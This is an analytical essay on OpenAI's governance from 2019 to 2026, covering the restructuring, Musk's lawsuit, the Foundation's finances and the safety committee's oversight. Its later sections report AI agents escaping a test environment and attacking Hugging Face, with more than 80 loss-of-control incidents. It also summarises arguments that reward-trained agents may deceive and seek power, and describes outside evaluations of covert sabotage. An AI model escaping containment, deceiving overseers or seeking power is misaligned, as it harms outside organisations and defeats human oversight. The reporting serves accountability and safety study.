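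The remaining explanation is that employees were protecting their shares. The pending sale makes this plausible, and the 97% who signed were far more than enough to make a dismissal backfire in the earlier bargaining example. But it is hard to infer motives from a letter that nearly everyone signed. Employees with small holdings signed as well as those with large ones, and Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Signing was also less risky once Microsoft had promised jobs. Murati feared that researchers would go to Google DeepMind or xAI, so they had other options even without that promise.

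Equity alone does not easily explain Sutskever's conduct. He told the jury that his stake was worth about $7 billion, which is 0.8% of a company valued at $852 billion. If he held the same fraction in November 2023, it was worth about $700 million at the price of the pending sale, and he still voted to dismiss Altman. He changed sides three days later, though his stake had not changed, and denied under oath that he had been worried about losing it. Murati also had serious complaints about Altman and still wanted him back. Both said that they feared for the company, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they thought the directors' complaints were true. However, people who own part of a company may find it easier to believe that the mission depends on the company's survival.

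If staff backed Altman mainly because of their shares, the directors removed him at a very bad time. After the share sale closed, staff would have had cash and somewhat less to lose, though most would still have owned shares. But waiting was also risky, because new directors friendly to Altman might have filled the empty seats and ended the majority against him.

Poor execution probably explains why the directors lost so quickly and completely. It is much less certain that a well-prepared board would have won, because competitors would still have wanted to hire the staff, and the staff would still have owned shares. Preparation might have given the directors a few weeks to persuade people. They had 52 pages of material to use, most of it from a colleague who was by then campaigning for Altman's return.

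The directors might also have done better by making smaller demands earlier. After ChatGPT launched, they could have required notice of every major release and had the safety board report to them directly. Few employees would have resigned over a reporting rule. If Altman had refused or evaded it, the directors would have had a simple reason to dismiss him that they could have published on the first day.

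## Whether the mission survives the need for capital: OpenAI's restructuring, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit has been bargaining with the company's investors since 2019. Each time OpenAI needed more money, investors could ask for something the nonprofit had kept. By the end of 2025, the nonprofit had become the richest charity in the United States, but it had given up its claim to OpenAI's largest possible profits and had come close to giving up control.

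### What investors asked for

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced its profit caps. Fortune (2019) reported that the deal made Microsoft OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it built. OpenAI later specified that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so the board could in principle end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring them AGI.

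The profit caps became looser. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to more than 600 times within a decade. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach the cap.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could turn their money into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. Unlike shareholders, lenders can demand repayment, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure could therefore have cost OpenAI nearly $27 billion in capital.

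In December 2024, OpenAI's directors published a restructuring plan under which the nonprofit would give up control of the company. OpenAI presented the plan as a way to make the nonprofit "sustainable", because the company's success would fund its work. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain point out that the plan envisaged a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate nonprofit, whose philanthropy had no explicit connection to AI safety. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

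### Who stopped the first plan

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan emerged and more than two months before OpenAI published it. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the decision followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Their offices have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also describes nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with them before it completed the restructuring.

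Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, signed by former staff and outside experts, came less than two weeks before the reversal. It urged the attorneys general to ask why safeguards that Altman had told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles in 2024. Jennings had been investigating for almost seven months by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter caused the reversal. The campaigners probably made it easier for the attorneys general to insist, by supplying legal arguments and showing that people would notice if they gave in. OpenAI never accepted those arguments. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that many of the legal claims in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

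OpenAI's competitors also tried to stop the plan. Meta asked Bonta to block it, The News International reported in December 2024. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, asked a federal judge to halt the conversion while his lawsuit was pending, and the judge refused. Musk also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which the company called an attempt to slow it down. The offer may still have helped the nonprofit, because directors who give up charitable assets have to show that they received a fair price, and that price could be compared with Musk's bid. But Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit, and only the attorneys general could credibly threaten to sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

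### What the nonprofit gave up and what it kept

When OpenAI announced the revised plan in May 2025, Musk's lawyer called it a "transparent dodge" because it still moved charitable assets into private hands (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The table shows what the nonprofit gave up and what it received in return when OpenAI completed the plan in October.

| | Before October 2025 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
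| Profits | Everything above the investors' caps | A shareholder's portion of all profits, and a warrant for more shares |
| AGI | Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it | Independent experts must verify a claim of AGI, and Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032 either way |
| Directors | The nonprofit's own board governed the whole business | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group |
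| Equity | No fixed percentage | 26% at closing; perhaps 22% now |
| Assets | About $14 million at the start of 2025 | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 |

Whether the nonprofit's new claim on profits is better than its old one depends on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose the old caps for all investors and staff had added up to $1 trillion (OpenAI has not published the real total). The nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion of returns and everything after that. With its 26% stake, it receives 26 cents of every dollar, ignoring the warrant and any later dilution.

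| Total returns | Nonprofit's amount with caps | Nonprofit's amount with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The exchange was good for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but bad for it if OpenAI creates as much value as its leaders predicted in 2019. The reported loosening of the caps makes that loss smaller. After ten years of 20% increases, caps of $1 trillion would have grown to $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received $3.8 trillion of the $10 trillion. The warrant would reduce the loss further if OpenAI's share price rose enough to trigger it.

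The exchange also changed the nonprofit's incentives. Under the caps, it gained only from extraordinary success, but now it also gains from ordinary growth.

OpenAI has not published a newer figure for the Foundation's stake. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion round at an $852 billion valuation (OpenAI, 2026), so the new investors were due about 14% of the company. If their shares diluted all existing shareholders equally, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, which would be worth around $275 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking. The $167 billion in the tax filing is an older figure, consisting of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to The New York Times as quoted by Slashdot.

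Dilution does not affect the Foundation's special voting rights, which belong to a separate class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors.

The deal gave Microsoft a contract for OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, in addition to its stake. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and Fortune (2025) reports that its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if the experts verify AGI. But the nonprofit's board can no longer cut Microsoft off from new models by announcing that OpenAI has reached AGI. Few people expected the board to use that power, but it was one of the board's few ways to put pressure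 on OpenAI's largest investor.

### Control or outside enforcement?

The nonprofit's own board proposed to give up control. This weakens the case that nonprofit control protects a mission from investors, because the people who held the power were willing to trade it for money. Giving up control also turned out to be unnecessary, since OpenAI went on to raise $122 billion with the nonprofit in control. The directors' defenders can still say that the directors owed loyalty to the mission, not to any particular structure, and sincerely believed the mission needed more capital than the old structure could attract.

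The attorneys general had power over the plan only because a nonprofit owned the business. DeepMind, by contrast, was bought by Google in 2014. Its founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. No public official had grounds to intervene, because DeepMind's owner was a for-profit company.

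Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped the status without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. He did not need any outsider's consent. At OpenAI, a similar change would now require the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general.

Outside enforcers kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI, and they had the authority to do so because it was a nonprofit. Without supervision, its board would probably have given up control in 2025.

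The attorneys general had their own priorities, however. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. CalMatters interviewed experts who thought the nonprofit's control might be only nominal (San Jose Inside reprinted the article as *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*). The newsletter Obsolete stressed that regulators had let OpenAI "kill its profit caps". Both attorneys general defended the mission's legal priority much more firmly than the nonprofit's claim to future profits.

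The settlement also does little to protect the nonprofit from its own directors, who can choose to give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of a change of control but would need a court order to stop it. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, and most of them had been directors when OpenAI published its December 2024 plan. The memorandum requires annual training, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, to remind directors on both boards that their duty is to the mission.

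Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks that the nonprofit's board at least tried to when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but he is right that the nonprofit has no public record of winning such a dispute.

Outside enforcement also depends on people willing to complain. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. OpenAI may have had legitimate questions about who was funding its opponents, but a small charity that has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena may be less willing to object next time.

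### What the jury did not decide

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by misusing money he gave for a particular charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk had given $38 million. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Microsoft was also a defendant.

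OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that his donations had no conditions attached. Musk wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder (2026) put the damages at $134 billion, while other reports put them at $150 billion.

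On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and that the jurors found any harm to Musk came before those dates.

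All of those dates fall before the release of ChatGPT and years before the 2025 restructuring, so the court never decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached it, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. Musk calls the result a "calendar technicality" and says the theft of a charity is beyond question, but he did not prove it. The verdict also does not show that OpenAI kept its promises to its donors.

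Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bloomberg Law describes the case as heading there with its core claims untested. The court had not ruled by early December 2026. A separate xAI appeal that reached the same court in the summer is about trade secrets. If Musk wins his appeal, the most likely result is another dispute over the facts, because the court would first have to decide whether he sued in time.

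### The missing word "safely"

A nonprofit's legally binding mission is in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it, while its tax forms only describe that mission. OpenAI agreed with California not to change the mission in its certificate. Delaware summarises this mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI Group has to adopt the same mission and publish the OpenAI Charter. Ebrahim still had some reason to worry when "safely" disappeared from the mission on OpenAI's tax forms, because directors are responsible for what their organisation tells the tax authorities.

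The new wording on the tax form therefore did not change OpenAI's legal mission. Ebrahim's evidence would matter more if OpenAI later tried to remove safety from the certificate itself. The attorneys general would learn of a proposed change to OpenAI Group's mission before it took effect.

### What the Foundation does with its money

OpenAI's nonprofit did very little charitable work for most of the time it controlled a fast-growing company. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary, according to the AP report *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. The grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling very capable AI, according to *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B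 Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (Observer, 2026).

The Foundation's grants rose in 2025, and that October it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it promised to give at least $1 billion within a year, and in May it set aside $250 million for workers and economies affected by AI. According to 凤凰网科技, citing The New York Times, by early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

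A billion dollars is a large philanthropic sum, but it is only 0.6% of $167 billion, and at that pace the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and is exempt from this rule, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion. It has fair reasons for starting slowly, since OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly and the Foundation was still looking for an executive director in March.

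The Foundation's independence from the company matters as much as its generosity. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its work on AI resilience, and a former OpenAI vice president leads another programme. They know the technology well, but they may find it harder to fund research that embarrasses their old colleagues. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of California nonprofits critical of OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". One test of its independence is whether it funds work that OpenAI's management dislikes.

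Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told AP that people tend to focus on the money, but that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is equally important. The Foundation could give away all $25 billion and still fail at its mission if the company it controls released something disastrous.

### Going public

OpenAI will soon need to satisfy public shareholders as well. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 and has not set a date, according to Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Reuters had reported in May that OpenAI was aiming for September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now puts the offering in the first half of 2027.

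Raising money privately has become harder too. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had reportedly raised $11 billion by early December. These reports point to slow sales and large losses, and nothing in them suggests that nonprofit control put investors off. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article, says that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast.

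On 3 December, Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was going to be a public company and would face more scrutiny of its business results. He wrote that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. According to NTV, managers asked staff to prioritize projects that would bring in revenue soon over those that would add users. The memo, as reported, does not mention shortening safety tests. But AI safety research often takes longer than six months and brings in no revenue, so a rule like this could reduce that work unless someone makes an exception.

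OpenAI had ample cash when Brockman wrote this, with more than $130 billion at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year. At that rate the money would last about three years, although OpenAI has also promised to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. The directors therefore had enough money to delay a model or postpone the share offering for safety's sake. The Foundation would bear some of the burden of a postponed offering, because it could turn its shares into grants much more easily after a public listing.

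## How OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee has used its powers since 2025

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of part-time directors of the OpenAI Foundation, holds the power at OpenAI to hold back a model for safety reasons. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had asked for delays and got them. Two months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI has not said what the committee knew beforehand.

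### The committee's powers

The committee began as an advisory body that would make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). According to OpenAI, he was still a member when Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later in 2024. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not published.

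The restructuring agreements of October 2025 preserved that authority and required OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before going ahead, and it can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The agreement with the California Attorney General gives the committee oversight of both the development and the release of models, so its remit should include tests of unreleased models.

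The Foundation's Class N shares support the committee's authority, because they would in principle let the Foundation replace a company board that ignored it.

On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that the attorneys general define these issues to include everything the committee's members do and decide in that role. The committee therefore may not consider investors' interests in any question it takes up. OpenAI has not explained what else counts as a safety or security issue. In a September audit, Not For Private Gain (2026) asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

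The committee's chair, currently Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This is a clear improvement on 2022, when, by Helen Toner's account, the nonprofit's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But this access does not help the chair discover problems that managers keep from the company's directors.

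The attorneys general receive advance notice of important changes to OpenAI's governance. For California, this includes any material change to the committee's authority. California's attorney general can also meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The notice rights do not cover particular releases or failed tests, so the attorneys general depend on those meetings or the news to learn about them.

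### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has used its power over releases. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. Because the committee has had its present authority since September 2024, one or both requests may have come before the restructuring.

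The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority even when a delay is expensive. It could also mean that the committee asked only for short delays, or that managers already thought the models needed more work. In that last case, the committee changed nothing, because an ordinary company would have waited too.

The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, or $1 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $50 million, so managers who expect the committee to ask for a particular test have a reason to run it early. The requests could thus make OpenAI more careful without the committee halting anything, though outsiders would see little of this effect.

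*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Kolter's testimony is some evidence against such a broad claim, but not much if the delays cost OpenAI little.

### Who does the committee's work

Not For Private Gain's September audit found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the audit, had wanted the committee to have its own staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations. The executive director it was seeking would also oversee grants, according to WTOP News.

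Staff matter because the committee's members have limited time to review incidents themselves. If the committee had five members who each worked one day a week for 50 weeks, they would have 250 working days a year between them. OpenAI has told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests. If the members did nothing else, they could spend about three days on each.

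According to Not For Private Gain, the company may be breaking its promise to support the nonprofit. But under the California agreement, the company must provide any staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. So the nonprofit may simply not have asked for them.

It could also hire its own staff, which would be better than borrowing them from the company, because borrowed staff would probably own company shares and expect to return to their old jobs. Fifty experts at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.03% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

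At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible explanation for the nonprofit's lack of staff. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable answer about research, since the company has the models and the computers, but it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to check the company's safety work.

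### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. If the company's board defied the safety committee, the Foundation could remove the company's directors, but most of the people voting would be deciding on their own removal.

The overlap helps in that directors who sit on both boards know the company's business, and the company board is unlikely to defy a nonprofit board with nearly the same members. This could be why Kolter met no pushback. But a nonprofit board is supposed to provide a second opinion, and the nine people on both boards have already formed a view as directors of the company.

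Many of them also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten directors who served before Christiano joined:

| Director | Tie |
| --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
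| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

These ties create different temptations. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the newest one quickly, but it would also suffer if that model were unsafe. A person who owns part of a supplier gains more directly from OpenAI's growth. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, says OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's original members, and a long delay to new models could reduce OpenAI's need for chips.

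As directors, all these people must consider only the mission when they decide about safety. But this rule is hard to enforce against a director who sincerely believes that what is good for OpenAI is good for humanity.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

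OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. According to Not For Private Gain's audit, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, a team noticed unexpected activity among the agents as early as May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June the staff who respond to such problems linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

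The attack followed within days, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that a system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but has not said whether the committee heard about the warning signs in May and June or had any part in the decision to resume testing.

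If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its members judged the risk badly even though they had no duty to investors. If it did not know, its approval right was useless, because it could not refuse something it had not heard of. The second seems more likely, since OpenAI's own staff did not see how serious the signs were. In that case the immediate failure was in monitoring, and even a very independent board might not have prevented it.

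The committee would have had little time to act even with better reporting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, 19 days after OpenAI's staff decided the test could continue. A committee that met once a month could easily have missed the whole sequence. The committee's known interventions came before releases, when OpenAI has a finished model and time to answer questions. But OpenAI tests unreleased models all the time. To oversee those tests, the committee would need a rule that certain events automatically stop a test and that staff report them to the chair the same day.

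Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, because the others stemmed from a vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI had early warnings and did not act on them properly. The incidents happened under a nonprofit (OpenAI), a trust (Anthropic) and a founder (Meta), so they give no sign that a nonprofit makes testing safer. They are only weak evidence that it makes testing more dangerous, since the companies may differ in how many risky tests they run and how much they disclose.

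### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September, OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

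Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* why he took the seat. He thinks AI may soon do AI research itself, and that each improvement could then produce more and better automated researchers. Six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. Developers also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to deceive people and seek power. He expects that if a company builds superintelligence without much better alignment, humans would permanently lose control of it and most people could die.

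Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to around 6% a year in the second and third years. He describes these numbers as a way to communicate his beliefs, not as the output of a model.

He does not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence about risks and slowing development where necessary. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

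OpenAI deserves some credit for appointing Christiano, who says publicly that the company's main product might kill most people. An ordinary board would probably hesitate to choose such a director. He also knows enough to recognise a weak safety argument, and he could embarrass OpenAI by resigning publicly if the committee ignored him. But he is one part-time member, and he can't review information he isn't given.

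The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline in the restructuring agreements, which required a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. The California agreement calls for a "current" director, which could mean somebody already on the board in October 2025 and would then exclude Christiano. The Delaware Department of Justice asks only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment met the requirement. Taken literally, California's wording would have required OpenAI to move an existing director off the company's board, leaving fewer people on both boards.

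### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

Not For Private Gain checked the restructuring agreements term by term in September 2026. The table shows its findings on the terms that matter most for control and the status of each term in early December.

| Promise | Finding in September | Position in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | No known change |
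| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant | No further use of the power is public |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | California is suing OpenAI over its safety practices |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | The support agreement is still not public |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | The board still decides who counts as independent |
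| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Undecided | Met, with Christiano |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Undecided | No report has appeared |

OpenAI does best on promises about its legal structure, which outsiders can easily check. Its compliance is more doubtful on promises about how people behave. The verdict "potentially noncompliant" is rightly cautious, because an accident does not prove that directors put profit first.

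The *OpenAI Report Card* is less careful. It finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, which is a fair description of a board on which two of 11 directors are independent of the company's board. It also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, based on a change to OpenAI's tax forms reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), but Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. The report card claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by its own account the closures took place over about two years, and one of the teams, AGI Readiness, closed in 2024.

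OpenAI describes its governance much more favourably. The Foundation says the committee oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI, and that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" make its governance stronger. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards at every stage: isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse after release. These safeguards are sensible, but after the Hugging Face incident it is important to know whether anyone outside management checks that they are working.

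OpenAI's annual report would be an obvious place to explain how the committee has used its powers. The agreements require the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but don't set a date. The first year ended on 28 October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when and why the committee delayed models, what resources the committee has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could give the length of each past delay and the general reason for it without revealing anything useful to competitors or hackers.

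GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example of what outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025. It set no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of risk, because OpenAI had promised to write those before any model reached that level. OpenAI then decided that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity while that framework was still in force. In August, OpenAI promised to update the framework and slowed some of its training in the meantime. It has since released the model.

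An independent committee should be most useful for decisions like this one, since the company was writing its safeguards as it went along. But the committee does not appear to have said publicly whether it delayed Astra, attached conditions to the release or simply approved it.

### California's lawsuit

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted the restructuring, he said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

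The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and misled the public about those safeguards. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

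OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its rivals did have incidents too, but that does not explain the difference between 80 and 27. A spokesperson also told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

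California had a financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which makes his oversight more credible than it looked in 2025, when the first term of his agreement kept OpenAI's headquarters in California.

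However, the lawsuit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances that apply to every kind of company, so Bonta could have brought similar claims against a developer that no nonprofit controls. The agreement entitles him to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". If that is accurate, his access under the agreement did not get him the information he needed.

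The fines could be small. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it might count many more violations, such as one for each misleading statement. The orders he is seeking matter much more. They would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and they could also give the safety committee a minimum standard to enforce.

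### Outside assessors

A committee without staff could get independent information from outside experts working inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The agreements are narrower than the promise, as thezvi explains in a review of their terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what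 happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

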